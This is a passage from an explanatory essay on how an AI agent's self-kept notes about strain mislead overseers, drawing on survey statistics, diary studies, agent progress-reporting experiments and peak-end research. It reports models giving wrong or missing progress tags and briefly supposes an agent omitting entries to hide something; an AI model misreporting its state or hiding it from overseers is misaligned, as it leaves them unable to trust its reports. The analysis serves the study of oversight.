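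The error can run in either direction. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with an official vaccination rate. Of these, 24 were significantly too high and five significantly too low. An agent's log can likewise understate strain. If the agent writes when it has time to spare, it might record 2 per cent of its 100 strained steps and 10 per cent of the other 900. The log would then hold two entries about strain and 90 about its absence, so strain would appear in 2.2 per cent of entries despite occurring in 10 per cent of steps.

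This log is far better by Meng's measure than the one with 62.5 per cent strain. It is wrong by only 7.8 points, which gives it an effective sample size of about 15, yet it contains almost nothing about the agent's difficulties. A log that never mentioned strain would be wrong by 10 points and have an effective sample size of 9. When a state is rare, an estimate near zero is never far off, so a respectable effective sample size gives little assurance to an overseer who is looking for trouble.

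### A longer log

If the agent works for 100,000 steps instead of 1,000, with the same rates of strain and recording, the log will hold 4,800 entries instead of 48. Strain will still appear in 62.5 per cent of them, and the effective sample size will still be a third of a step. An overseer would be much more confident in the 62.5 per cent figure, though it would be just as wrong, because the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would narrow from about 49–76 per cent to about 61–64 per cent.

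Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the identity to a poll before the 2024 US election. It derives that, if the share recorded and the correlation stay fixed, the number of standard errors between the estimate and the truth grows with the square root of the sample size. In the agent's case, a hundred times as many entries would raise that number from 7.5 to 75.

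A bias stays the same size as the sample grows. Bradley and colleagues had written that larger samples "compound" small biases, and a reader objected that the biases merely persist. Shiro Kuriwaki, one of the paper's lead authors, agreed in a blog exchange, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), but added that bias makes up more of the total error as random error shrinks.

Asking the agent to write more often may not help either. If it doubles both recording rates, to 60 and 4 per cent, each 1,000 steps will produce 96 entries, still with 62.5 per cent strain. The quantity term in the identity improves, but the correlation rises from 0.39 to 0.57 and cancels the gain. For a state that is either present or absent, Meng's formula can be rewritten to show why:

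effective sample size = (*f*/Δ)² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the true share of strained steps and Δ is the gap between the two recording rates. Doubling both rates doubles *f* and Δ together. Even an agent that recorded every strained step would produce the same 62.5 per cent if it recorded one in fifteen of the others.

Recording more steps improves the estimate only if it reduces the ratio between the recording rates for strained and ordinary steps. Suppose 10 per cent of steps are strained and the agent records 30 per cent of them. If it raised its recording rate for ordinary steps from 2 to 10 per cent, strain would fall from 62.5 to 25 per cent of entries. An overseer who wants a better estimate from this agent should therefore want more notes about uneventful steps, which are probably the notes that look least worth writing. Correcting the estimate afterwards would require some outside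 knowledge of the recording rates.

### A false trend

A biased log can also mislead an overseer about whether things are getting better or worse. Suppose that over the next 1,000 steps, the agent is strained 200 times instead of 100. It is also busier, and it records only 10 per cent of strained steps instead of 30 per cent. It still records 2 per cent of other steps. The number of strained steps in the log falls from 30 to 20, although the actual number has doubled.

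| | First 1,000 steps | Next 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Strained steps | 100 | 200 |
| Entries reporting strain | 30 | 20 |
| Other entries | 18 | 16 |
| Strain as a share of entries | 62.5% | 55.6% |

Strain has doubled, but both the number of entries about it and their share of the log have fallen. To find the change in the number of entries, multiply the change in strain by the change in its recording rate, here 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. When strain doubles, the number of entries stays the same if the recording rate halves, and drops if the rate falls further, which makes strain appear to have eased.

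If the recording rate had stayed at 30 per cent, the count of strain entries would have doubled from 30 to 60, matching the real increase in strain. Strain's share of all entries would have risen only from 62.5 to 78.9 per cent, an increase of about a quarter. When recording rates are steady, an overseer should therefore chart the number of strain entries per 1,000 steps, taking the number of steps from the execution log, and ignore strain's share of the entries.

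Dempsey found a similar problem with the share of COVID tests that came back positive. When researchers divide one day's share by the previous day's, the errors can cancel, but only if the share of people tested, the data quality and the prevalence all stay constant. The last condition excludes the changes in prevalence that the researchers want to detect.

The dispute over the vaccine surveys was also mainly about how well biased data can show a trend. Bradley and colleagues argued that the two large surveys got the trend wrong as well, because both exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the Facebook survey, replied that they had designed it to detect changes, and that its growing error did not mean its respondents had changed their behaviour. They illustrated this with a population of two equal groups, in which the second is half as likely as the first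 to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to respond. In this model the survey always gives 1.2 times the true rate, so the gap grows from 3 points when 15 per cent of people are vaccinated to 12 points when 60 per cent are, although nobody's willingness to respond has changed. Bradley and colleagues accept that the error can grow in this way while behaviour stays the same.

The survey data partly fit the model. In the first months of the vaccination campaign, each state's survey estimates rose roughly linearly with the official figures, though the slopes differed between states and fell later. Reinhart and Tibshirani have a good case that the survey tracked the direction of change, but Bradley and colleagues were right that it mismeasured the size of the change in percentage points. The direction was also easier to get right than it would be for an agent's strain, because the share of people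 who have ever had a vaccine dose can hardly fall.

*Confidence in the dynamic spread of epidemics under biased sampling conditions* (2020) concludes that five-day trends in COVID cases are usable if the bias in testing was constant over those days. In many US states, however, the share of positive tests fell as testing expanded, which suggests that the bias was changing. An agent's recording rate could be even less steady, because the state the overseer is trying to track may affect whether the agent writes an entry.

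### What silence reveals

Most steps have no entry, and a missing entry should give an overseer very little reassurance that nothing was wrong. In the original example, 952 steps have no entry, and the agent was strained at 70 of them, or about 7.4 per cent. Before looking at the log, the overseer would have put the chance of strain at 10 per cent.

Suppose an agent is strained in 100 of 1,000 steps, and it records 2 per cent of the strained steps and 10 per cent of the others. Of the 908 steps without an entry, 98 are strained. That is 10.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all steps, so a missing entry is a slightly bad sign. A missing entry is reassuring only when the agent records nearly all of its strained steps. If it recorded 95 per cent of them and 2 per cent of the others, only about 0.6 per cent of the steps without an entry would be strained.

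A long silence can be more informative than a short one. Suppose that a stretch of ten steps is either strained throughout or not strained at all, with a 10 per cent chance of strain, and that the agent decides afresh at each step whether to write. With the original rates of writing, 30 per cent at strained steps and 2 per cent at others, ten silent steps reduce the chance of strain to about 0.4 per cent. But an agent too absorbed to write at one step may well be too absorbed at the next. If it stayed silent throughout 70 per cent of its strained stretches, ten silent steps would reduce the chance only to just under 9 per cent.

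These calculations assume that a reporter leaves things out from habit. If it left them out to hide something, the overseer would have another reason to distrust it.

### Which uses survive

Biased recording does least harm to an overseer who only wants to notice a problem, and it can even help. If the agent records 30 per cent of its strained steps and decides independently each time, a ten-step stretch of strain has a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one entry. If it wrote the same 48 entries without favouring any state, it would record 4.8 per cent of its steps, and the chance would be only 39 per cent. The log that exaggerates strain sixfold is therefore much better for detecting strain than an unbiased log of the same length. If the agent instead under-records strain, logging only 2 per cent of strained steps, the chance falls to 18 per cent.

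| How the agent records | Noticing a problem | Estimating how common strain is | Following a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate in every state | Depends on the rate | Reliable, apart from chance | Reliable, apart from chance |
| Strain more often, at steady rates | Good | Too high | Reliable if based on counts per step |
| Strain less often, at steady rates | Poor | Too low | Counts correct on average but often too small |
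| Rates that change over time | Varies with the current rate | Unreliable | Unreliable |

Small counts make changes in strain hard to detect even when recording rates are steady. If the agent records 2 per cent of strained steps and the number of strained steps doubles from 100 to 200, the expected number of entries rises from two to four, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

A reader cannot tell from the log which row of the table applies. An agent that was strained at 625 of its 1,000 steps, and recorded 4.8 per cent of both its strained and its unstrained steps, would also write 30 entries reporting strain and 18 reporting no strain.

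## Which moments people and agents leave unrecorded

To find out which moments a log leaves out, researchers need a second record of the same period. Studies of human diaries have sometimes had one, such as a sensor in the diary or an audio recorder that the participant wore. There is less evidence about agents, and most of it concerns progress reports or complaints about tools, with little on strain.

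### Diaries checked against a second record

*Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003) describes a study in which people with chronic pain were asked to record their pain three times a day for 21 days. Some used a paper diary in a binder with hidden sensors that registered when it was opened. They handed in cards for 90 per cent of the assigned times, but the sensors showed that they had made only 11 per cent of the entries on time. On 32 per cent of the days nobody opened the binder, yet the patients handed in more than 90 per cent of the cards for those days. Other patients used an electronic diary that time-stamped each entry and had features to encourage completion, and they made 94 per cent of their entries on time. Invivodata, one of the organisations behind the study, supplied electronic diaries for clinical trials, so it had an interest in this result.

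An agent's notes could mislead in the same way, since an agent can write a note at 07:00 and label it 03:00. An overseer can catch this more easily than the pain researchers could, because the execution log shows when the agent wrote to the file. But this check can't show what the agent never wrote down.

Electronic diaries make faking harder, but people still skip prompts. According to Stone and colleagues, reviews of experience-sampling studies put typical completion at 70 to 85 per cent. Such averages can hide large differences between people. In *mHealth and wearable technology should replace motor diaries to track motor fluctuations*, 34 people with Parkinson's disease had to record their movement symptoms every half hour for six days, a total of 288 possible entries each. One group of 18 missed an average of 24 entries, while another group of 15 missed an average of 71. The second group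 also made its entries more than four hours late on average, compared with one hour for the first. Participants filled in their hours of sleep after waking, which probably lengthened both delays, but many of the late entries must still have been made from memory.

Skipped prompts are harmless if they are unrelated to what the researcher is measuring. Sun, Rhemtulla and Vazire (2021) looked for such a relationship in *Eavesdropping on Missing Data*. For a week, 228 university students answered up to four prompts a day while wearing a device that recorded the sound around them. The recordings showed what the students were doing even when they missed a prompt. The researchers coded 46 features of the recordings, compared them across 3,678 answered and missed prompts, and found very little evidence that missing a prompt was related to what such studies usually measure.

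Sun and colleagues limit this reassurance to relatively healthy students. Their method also works best for things that make a sound. A recorder can pick up an argument, but a student sitting alone feeling miserable may sound much like one reading alone.

Other studies have found skipping that would bias results. Stone and colleagues cite work showing that people answer fewer prompts while they are drinking alcohol or exercising, so a study of either behaviour would undercount it. The effect of mood is harder to establish, because a skipped prompt leaves no mood rating. Researchers have mostly had to use the person's mood at the last prompt they answered, which predicts little about whether they will skip the next one. But someone who felt fine at two o'clock may have skipped the four o'clock prompt because of something that happened at three.

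A second diary can fill gaps in the first. *Electronic versus paper diaries* followed patients having radiation therapy for head and neck cancer, who kept one diary on paper and another by telephone. They used 40 doses of pain medication on the 98 days when they completed only the paper diary, and two doses on the 115 days when they completed only the telephone diary. That is more than twenty times as many doses per day on the paper-only days.

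Patients may have skipped the call on their worst days. Or they may have recorded doses more readily on paper than over the telephone, in which case the days they skipped may have been much like the days they called. Either way, an analyst with only the telephone diary would have missed the 40 doses.

These studies show that entries go missing but provide less evidence about why. A moment can go unrecorded for at least three reasons: the person or agent doesn't notice the state, is too occupied to record it, or takes the request's wording to mean that it isn't worth recording. These causes can operate together, but they leave out different moments.

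### States that go unnoticed

Toledo, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Support for the coverage EMA*, tested how well people report a single event whose timing the researchers knew exactly. Participants watched two hours of documentaries about ocean life, with one burst of thunder inserted for either 15 or 45 seconds. The thunder was either about 13 decibels louder than the film's usual volume or about 3 decibels louder, roughly the smallest difference people can hear. Immediately after the film, the researchers asked participants whether they had heard anything like thunder, gunshots, explosions or rumbling.

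Of the 1,000 people who finished, about a quarter failed to report exactly one such sound, and most of these reported none. The quiet and short versions were the easiest to miss. Of the 88 people assigned to long, loud thunder half an hour into the film, 73 remained in the final analysis, which included only people who had reported the sound correctly. Of the 86 assigned to short, quiet thunder half an hour before the end, 33 remained. Some of the others had dropped out of the study, but too few to explain the difference.

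Forgetting doesn't explain it well either, because the later sound had less time to fade from memory. More likely, people never took in the faint sound, perhaps because their attention had weakened after an hour and a half. They were also asked about the sound directly, an advantage that an agent writing volunteered entries lacks.

Agents may leave strain that builds up over forty failed attempts unrecorded, as people do with quiet thunder, because it has no clear beginning. Zou and colleagues found that a model can also hold information about a change in its state without reporting it.

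Reports of progress are easier to test than reports of strain, because a researcher can work out how far a task has got. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had models handle simulated customers of a telecoms company. The models had to end every message to the customer with a tag giving the stage of the task: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. The researchers determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment, without looking at the model's own tag.

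Wang and colleagues ran the full set of tasks on eleven deployments, each a model together with the settings and service that run it. Although all eleven had the same instruction, seven included a tag at 93 to 100 per cent of the points where one was due, and the other four at only 0.6 to 10 per cent. An overseer who replaced one deployment with another could therefore lose almost all the reports, even though the work was the same.

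Including a tag was no guarantee that it was right, as the results for four successive OpenAI models show.

| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |

*Percentage of points at which the model gave the correct stage, from Wang and colleagues.*

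GPT-6 Astra originally scored zero at every stage because it wrapped every reply in a data format that the scoring program rejected. Wang and colleagues removed the wrapping from its replies, and from about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, before they calculated the figures above. An overseer whose software also rejected the wrapped replies would have concluded that GPT-6 Astra never reported its progress.

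The older models were poor at tagging their own stage once they had started to change things. Among the five models that were least accurate mid-task, 82 to 90 per cent of the wrong but correctly formatted tags named a stage that the model had already left. For example, a model that had just changed a customer's settings would report that it was about to act. Accuracy also fell as the work went on. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the correct tag 30.5 per cent of the time in the first fifth of the partly done stage and 5.1 per cent in the last fifth.

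Wang and colleagues warn that these errors, which look like a failure to notice progress, do not prove that the models' internal picture of the task was out of date. A model might have just repeated its previous tag. That would fit the way the errors clustered. In 67 per cent of GPT-4.1's conversations with two or more reports from the partly done stage, every one of those reports was wrong. But most of those conversations involved several faults at once, so the model may also have lost track of a complicated job.

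In newer models the errors moved to the end of the task. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash tagged the stage correctly 74 to 100 per cent of the time when the task was partly done, but only 48 to 64 per cent once it was complete. Every wrong tag at completion named an earlier stage, so these models were understating their progress.

Some of these errors may reflect a different understanding of "completed". In some tasks the correct outcome was to transfer the customer to a human, and GPT-6 Astra reported completion in none of the 18 opportunities after it had done so. In other tasks, it never reported completion in the 42 cases where the customer had not yet written something like "works" or "thanks". It may have been waiting for confirmation, which is reasonable for an agent that cannot see the customer's telephone, though Wang and colleagues' data cannot establish that caution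 was the cause. The weakness also depended on the setting. In a separate scripted test by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 reported completion correctly 98.8 per cent of the time.

### Work that crowds out the entry

A person can be fully aware of a state and still be unable to record it. In *Pelargonium sidoides root extract for the treatment of acute cough*, a small drug trial, some patients felt too sick to complete their symptom diaries. Researchers may most need to know about days like these.

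The entry may also come late. Stone and colleagues describe a person who is in pain when the prompt arrives, waits until the pain has eased and then gives a low rating. The diary looks complete, and the person may have honestly rated the pain they felt when they wrote the entry. Comparing immediate and delayed answers would show little difference, because people who waited for their pain to ease never recorded the high ratings.

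Wang and colleagues' scripted test of twelve short scheduling and customer support tasks shows something similar in agents. In one example, a user asks the model to move a meeting and then notify the participants. After moving the meeting, the model should report its progress to the user and add the correct tag. It might instead write the report without a tag, or send the notifications without reporting first.

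Six of the seven models in the main comparison reported correctly much less often during the task than at the end, with gaps of 29 to 89 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, reported correctly 97.9 per cent of the time at the end but only 2.9 per cent after the first step. GPT-5.5 was the exception, with a gap of about 4 points that could have been chance. In most of the failures during the task, the model left out the tag or took an action instead of reporting. Wrong tags, the main problem with the telecoms customers, accounted for less than 14 points at any stage.

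The researchers told the models the true stage in some runs to test whether they lacked that information. In the six models that had a gap, this closed at most about a sixth of it. In other runs the tag was a fixed word, so the models did not need to know their progress, and that did not generally close the gap either. Not knowing the stage they had reached was therefore not the main reason these models failed to report.

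A reminder placed immediately before the model's answer reduced missing tags but made little difference to how often a model acted instead of reporting. The largest overall improvement was 9.3 points. An overseer could therefore expect a reminder to help when an agent stops to write a message but forgets the tag, and to help less when the agent doesn't stop.

The instructions required a tag whenever the model replied in words and prohibited one when it called a tool, so a model that went straight on to the notifications without reporting had arguably followed them. Whether or not this was a mistake, the overseer gets no report. A log that relies on pauses in the work will contain little about the stretches in which the agent doesn't pause.

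The models had no such difficulty once the work was over. When they only had to add a short marker to the final reply, nine models did so correctly 99 per cent of the time. In the main test, most models sent another report after the task had ended in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, although none was due.

Missing reports can also stop an agent's work. In a separate set of runs, Wang and colleagues used software that stopped the agent if it replied without a tag. Missing tags ended 22.7 per cent of these runs, while false reports of completion ended 1.6 per cent.

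The coding agents that Reed and colleagues studied did not have to write anything. Two models that are now old, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, worked through 34 programming puzzles several times. In some runs they had a journal, a simple social network shared with other agents, or both. They wrote 1,142 journal entries but opened an existing entry only 122 times.

Agents wrote some entries when they were struggling. In a puzzle about a grid of hexagons, an agent failed the tests for five rounds, used its journal to analyze its mistake in detail, and solved the puzzle two rounds later. An agent without a journal took 15 rounds. Other entries were plans an agent wrote before producing any code. The entries Reed and colleagues quote are about the puzzles, so an overseer would have to infer any strain from phrases like "I hit a rounding issue".

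The agents did not write much more often on hard puzzles. Across the 816 runs in which they had a journal, they wrote about 1.4 entries per run. On the hardest puzzles, meaning those that had cost the most to solve without the extra tools, Sonnet 3.7 wrote 1.8 entries per run and Sonnet 4 wrote 1.6. But these puzzles also took more turns, or calls to the model. Dividing entries by the average number of turns gives about 2.9 entries per 100 turns across all puzzles, compared with 2.9 for Sonnet 3.7 and 1.9 for Sonnet 4 on their hardest puzzles. This calculation is rough because it uses published averages and includes only six hard puzzles for one model and four for the other. It suggests that the agents wrote an entry or two per task and did not write more often per turn when a task took longer.

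On hard puzzles, Sonnet 3.7 visited the social network after completing the task in 28 to 33 per cent of runs, and Sonnet 4 did so in 17 to 25 per cent. Reed and colleagues call this "celebratory browsing", and in 86 per cent of these cases the agent had not used the network while working on the puzzle. If an agent's notes follow the same pattern, they will cover the relief after a problem better than the problem itself.

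Keeping a journal may also have changed how the agents worked. Agents whose only extra tool was a journal solved the hard puzzles at 15 to 40 per cent lower cost than agents with no extra tools, although the savings were much smaller when Reed and colleagues repeated the experiment a month later. If writing about a problem helps an agent get past it, agents will tend to do better after the moments they record, and unrecorded struggles may last longer.

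### Wording that sets the threshold

An agent that notices a state and has time to record it must still decide whether it belongs in the log. People base that decision on how others present a diary to them and what happens to it afterwards. More than a third of the patients in the cough trial stopped their diaries early, some because they had finished the trial medicine or started antibiotics and did not realise that they should keep recording. *The perceptions and attitudes of patients with epilepsy* found that the things that put some patients off seizure diaries included doctors who did not check the diary and the painful reminder of their condition.

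An agent remembers past appointments only if its notes preserve them, so it depends more heavily than a person does on the wording in front of it. Lovable, a company whose agent builds apps for people who mostly can't program, had to find suitable wording by trial and error. *We Gave Our Agent a Vent Tool* (Verbeek, 2026) is the company's own account of a tool that lets the agent complain. The agent decides when to use it, and each message goes straight to a channel that Lovable's engineers read. The first message reported that one of the agent's tools failed on filenames with unusual characters, such as non-breaking spaces. The bug had been in the code for months, and the engineers fixed it within minutes.

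Verbeek found the threshold for complaints difficult to set. If the instructions encouraged complaints too strongly, the engineers would get a flood of remarks like "I had to think for a moment". If they encouraged complaints too weakly, the agent would try the same broken tool ten times and give up without reporting it. Verbeek eventually removed most of the explicit criteria, kept a few examples of wanted and unwanted complaints, and left the rest to the model's judgement. This worked better than any set of rules that Verbeek or an AI had written. Because the threshold now depends partly on the model's judgement, a new model may complain more or less often about the same problems.

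About 20 per cent of the messages pointed to a problem that Lovable could fix by changing its code, and the company was making roughly ten such fixes a day. But that percentage covers only the messages the agent sent. Verbeek gives no count of the problems the agent met and did not report, so the share it reported is unknown.

Lovable may have had the means to estimate how often its agent struggles without complaining. It uses other language models to judge when a user is stuck, from signs such as repeated requests for the same thing, and checks their judgements against conversations that people have labelled. The company could count how many of the conversations with a stuck user produced a complaint from the agent. The estimate would be rough because a user can be stuck without the agent struggling, but the two should often occur together.

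Complaints from the agent rose sharply when Lovable's platform had technical problems. In some cases they arrived before the company's other automatic systems had raised an alarm, and they often contained useful information about the cause. Outages are the easiest problem for such a tool to reveal because they are sudden, stop the work and affect many copies of the agent at once. Even if only one copy in a hundred complained, the engineers would still see a spike. When a single agent gradually loses its way, the tool records nothing unless that agent complains.

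The tool can also inflate the number of complaints. One agent sent 43 messages from a single project within minutes. It had complained about something, found that it was mistaken and tried to withdraw the complaint. It had no tool for this, so it used the complaint tool, which sent another complaint, and it then apologised for that in the same way. Lovable responded by limiting the agent to one complaint per message. Before the limit, a count of complaints would have included this one false alarm 43 times, and the limit could lower later counts even if the platform didn't improve.

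The name of a field can also affect what an agent writes. The private journal tool, whose "feelings" field was renamed "reflections", shows how this might happen. Reed and colleagues used a modified copy of an earlier version of the tool. The agent whose answer prompted the change took "feelings" to mean only emotional processing, so it had no obvious place for an entry that mixed thinking, noticing and emotion. If the field had a broader name, the agent said, "I'd use it constantly". It also asked for a place for observations of a sentence or two, and the tool's developer added a field for them.

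The developer deliberately stopped the tool from accepting the old name. Claude wrote the post about the change at the developer's request, and claimed there that agents that saw both names would choose whichever one their training favoured. The post gives no count of entries before and after the change. The evidence is one agent's answer to a direct question, and an agent's prediction of what it would write is a self-report that may be wrong. Still, the complaint is plausible, and an overseer could easily test it by giving some agents the old name and others the new one.

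The new field also kept the old assurance that nobody will ever see the entry. This may encourage frank entries, but it makes the journal awkward to use for monitoring. An overseer who reads the journal makes the assurance false. If the overseer removes the assurance, the agents may start leaving out things they used to write.

Wording can have a stronger effect than moving a threshold. In an experiment with 18 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, each model played a data scientist who had to finish a sales report by five o'clock. The user had the figures but kept putting off sending them. In some conversations, the instructions told the model to call the user Michael if it was upset with him, Mikey if it was happy with him, and Mike otherwise. The name worked as a small self-log with an entry in every message.

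The Gemini models always used "Michael" at some point, and did so early. Anthropic's models nearly always used it too, but later in the conversation, when the user was ruling out any help. OpenAI's newer models rarely used it. When the same information about the names came from a tool that looked up the user's name, the Anthropic and OpenAI models mostly kept to "Mike", although the user behaved just as badly.

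The instruction changed the models' tone as well as the name. When the models were told nothing about being upset, they stayed friendly or neutral through the whole day of delays. When the instruction mentioned it, many of them began to sound upset, even though the user's lines were the same, and Gemini 3.1 Pro told the user that it was "incredibly upset". The experimenter could not tell whether the models were acting a part the instruction had suggested or the word "upset" had put them into something like that state.

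The name also didn't always match the tone. The experimenter rated 150 messages with the names hidden, and a third of those that had contained "Michael" sounded neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, used the name in a message that was firm but showed no obvious frustration. It may have inferred that a person in its position would be upset and chosen the name for that reason. If an overseer adds a field for strain to an agent's log, the agent might make some entries for the same reason, and reports of strain could increase the day the field appears even if the work is no harder.

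## How peaks and endings shape a summary written afterwards

An agent that records nothing about its internal state while it works may still describe that state afterwards, in a closing report or in notes for its next session. Such a retrospective summary covers the whole period, with no gaps between entries. But its writer has to reconstruct what happened and then judge how bad the period was overall, and people make mistakes in both.

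Suppose an agent rated its strain from 1 to 7 every hour, and an overseer wanted a single figure for an eight-hour night. The overseer could add up the ratings, so that a longer period of strain counted for more, or average them, which would ignore the length of the night. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) argue that adding a bad moment to an episode should always make the overall judgement worse, a principle they call temporal monotonicity. Adding up the ratings satisfies this principle, but averaging them can violate it, because a mildly bad hour after several terrible ones lowers the average.

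People's memories tend to follow neither method. According to the peak-end rule, remembered experience depends mostly on the most intense moment (the peak) and the last one. Duration neglect is the related finding that the length of an episode has very little influence. In its simplest form, the rule predicts

remembered strain = (peak + end) / 2

This can reverse the order of two nights.

| | Hourly ratings | Total | Average | Peak-end |
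|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long struggle, then solved | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 43 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Calm night, then a failure | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 13 | 1.6 | 6.0 |

If agents' summaries followed the rule, an overseer would conclude that the second agent had the harder night.

### Films, cold water and colonoscopies

Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people short plotless films, ranging from penguins at play to an amputation. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. Viewers rated their feelings continuously while watching and gave an overall rating at the end. A weighted average of the peak and final ratings predicted the overall rating well, and including the film's length did not improve the prediction.

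Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether the same tendency could lead people to choose more pain. In a short trial, 32 male students each held one hand in painfully cold water (14 °C) for 60 seconds. In a long trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree. Some students did the long trial first. They used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. The ratings were about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials and fell by an average of 2.65 points during the last 30 seconds of the long trial.

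The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more. The preference depended on how much relief the warmer water brought. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so the result did not depend on rating the pain as it happened.

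Kahneman and colleagues argue that the students knew which trial was longer but did not use that knowledge. The evidence that they knew is modest, since only 17 of the 32 said the long trial had lasted longer, while nine saw no difference and six thought it was shorter. The students' choices correlated weakly with which trial they thought was longer (0.16) and strongly with which they remembered as less uncomfortable (0.80). If agents behave similarly, recording how long a struggle lasted would not ensure that the length affects the agent's summary of it.

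The choices show that most students weren't minimising their total pain, but not that they were judging by the peak and the end. Someone who judged by average pain could also have preferred the long trial if the extra half-minute was milder than the average of the first minute.

The peak-end pattern also appears when people judge someone else's experience. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people read a series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made every five minutes by another person, and judged the whole episode. They considered the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it only added five minutes of discomfort. The total rises from 15 to 19, the average falls slightly from 5 to 4.75, and the peak-end score falls from 8 to 6. Across all the series, the peak and the end together explained 94 per cent of the variance in the judgements, and duration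 added only 3 per cent. These readers had a complete log, as an overseer might. Even if an agent is prompted for regular ratings, an overseer who skims them could therefore still make the same mistake.

In a study published in 1996, Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman asked 154 patients to rate their pain every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, a bowel examination with a flexible camera. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. Pain at its worst and at the end predicted patients' overall judgements well, both immediately afterwards and a month later, while duration had no significant effect. The judgements of the doctor and nurse, who had not seen the patients' ratings, also depended on the worst and last moments and not on duration.

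In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) then changed how the procedure ended for half of the 682 patients in a randomised trial. The doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in these patients' rectums for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than the earlier stages. The doctor learned which patients would have this ending only in the last stage, so knowing could not affect how the earlier stages were done. These patients rated their pain in the last three minutes at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 in the other group. Afterwards they rated the total discomfort at 4.4, compared with 4.9 in the other group.

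A better ending therefore made patients remember the procedure more favourably, but only by half a point. The trial was a weak test of duration neglect, because the changed procedures were only about a minute longer on average. The effect of the milder ending on behaviour was uncertain. Over the following years, 53 per cent of patients with the milder ending returned for another colonoscopy and 48 per cent of the others did, a difference that could be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' medical history, their reason for having the procedure and its findings.

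Patients who remembered more discomfort were less likely to return, but the pain they reported during the procedure did not significantly predict whether they would. A summary can thus be a poor record of an episode and still help predict what someone does next. This could be even more true of an agent that starts its next session from its own summary. If the agent wrote that a tool was hopeless, it may avoid that tool, even if the tool failed only once, at the end.

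### Whether an average would predict just as well

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes from studies of the peak-end rule. Peak-end scores correlated with people's overall judgements at 0.58 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), which corresponds to about a third of the variance in those judgements (0.58² ≈ 0.34). Duration had essentially no effect. The first moment, the least intense moment and the trend over the episode all predicted the judgements less well than the peak and end did.

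However, the overall average predicted people's judgements about as well as the peak and end did, which is the main objection to the rule. A procedure that hurts a great deal on average will usually also have a painful peak and a painful end, so these could predict memory even if people were remembering the average. In the 2003 trial, average pain had the strongest correlation with remembered discomfort, at 0.56, compared with 0.44 for peak pain and 0.33 for final pain.

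Experiments that change only the ending can partly address the objection. In the trial, the milder ending also lowered average pain from 3.7 to 3.5. Based on the published correlation and the spread of the ratings, patients whose average pain was one point higher remembered about 0.7 points more discomfort. The lower average would explain only about 0.15 of the half-point difference in remembered discomfort, so the ending probably had an effect of its own.

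Researchers usually cannot control how an episode ends in daily life, so they use regression. They predict the remembered rating from the average rating during the episode, then check whether adding the peak and final ratings improves the prediction.

In *How was your day?*, Neubauer, Scott and colleagues (2020) compared ratings of feelings made during the day with evening ratings of the whole day in two groups of adults. The first group was 242 people in the Bronx, who rated their feelings when prompted five times a day for two weeks, and each evening rated how they had felt that day. The second was 175 people in Syracuse, New York, who did the same for three weeks spread over about 18 months. The average of the day's ratings explained 35 per cent of the day-to-day variation in evening ratings of negative feelings in the first group and 44 per cent in the second. For positive feelings, the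 figures were 38 and 39 per cent.

Peaks and endings added little to the prediction. For negative feelings, the day's worst and last ratings both improved it in each group, but in the second group they explained only another 2 per cent of the variation. For positive feelings, the last rating improved the prediction only in the first group. The day's highest rating did not improve it in either group as a whole, though it did among the oldest participants in the second group.

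The studies with five prompts a day may understate the peak-end rule. In the colonoscopy studies, a rating every minute would catch the worst moment or come close to it. With five prompts in a waking day, the worst moment probably fell between prompts, and the last prompt could come hours before bedtime. Such gaps affect the average less, so the regression makes it look like a better predictor than it is relative to the peak and the end. An overseer with only occasional ratings from an agent would also struggle to tell whether the agent's summary had exaggerated a peak or reported one that the ratings had missed.

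Evening ratings also exaggerated negative feelings. In the first group, they were 3 points higher on a 0-to-100 scale than the average of the day's ratings. The gap was 4.3 points among people aged 25 to 40 and 1.6 among those aged 53 to 65. People whose evening ratings depended more on the worst moment tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that peaks account for part of the exaggeration. There was no gap for positive feelings in the first group and a very small one in the second.

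A person's condition at the time of writing can also affect the summary. *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* reports that people who were more tired in the evening recalled more fear, sadness and anger, and less happiness, than one would expect from their ratings during the day. An agent writes its summary with the latest results in its context, so a final success or failure might have a comparable effect, even though an agent does not get tired in this sense.

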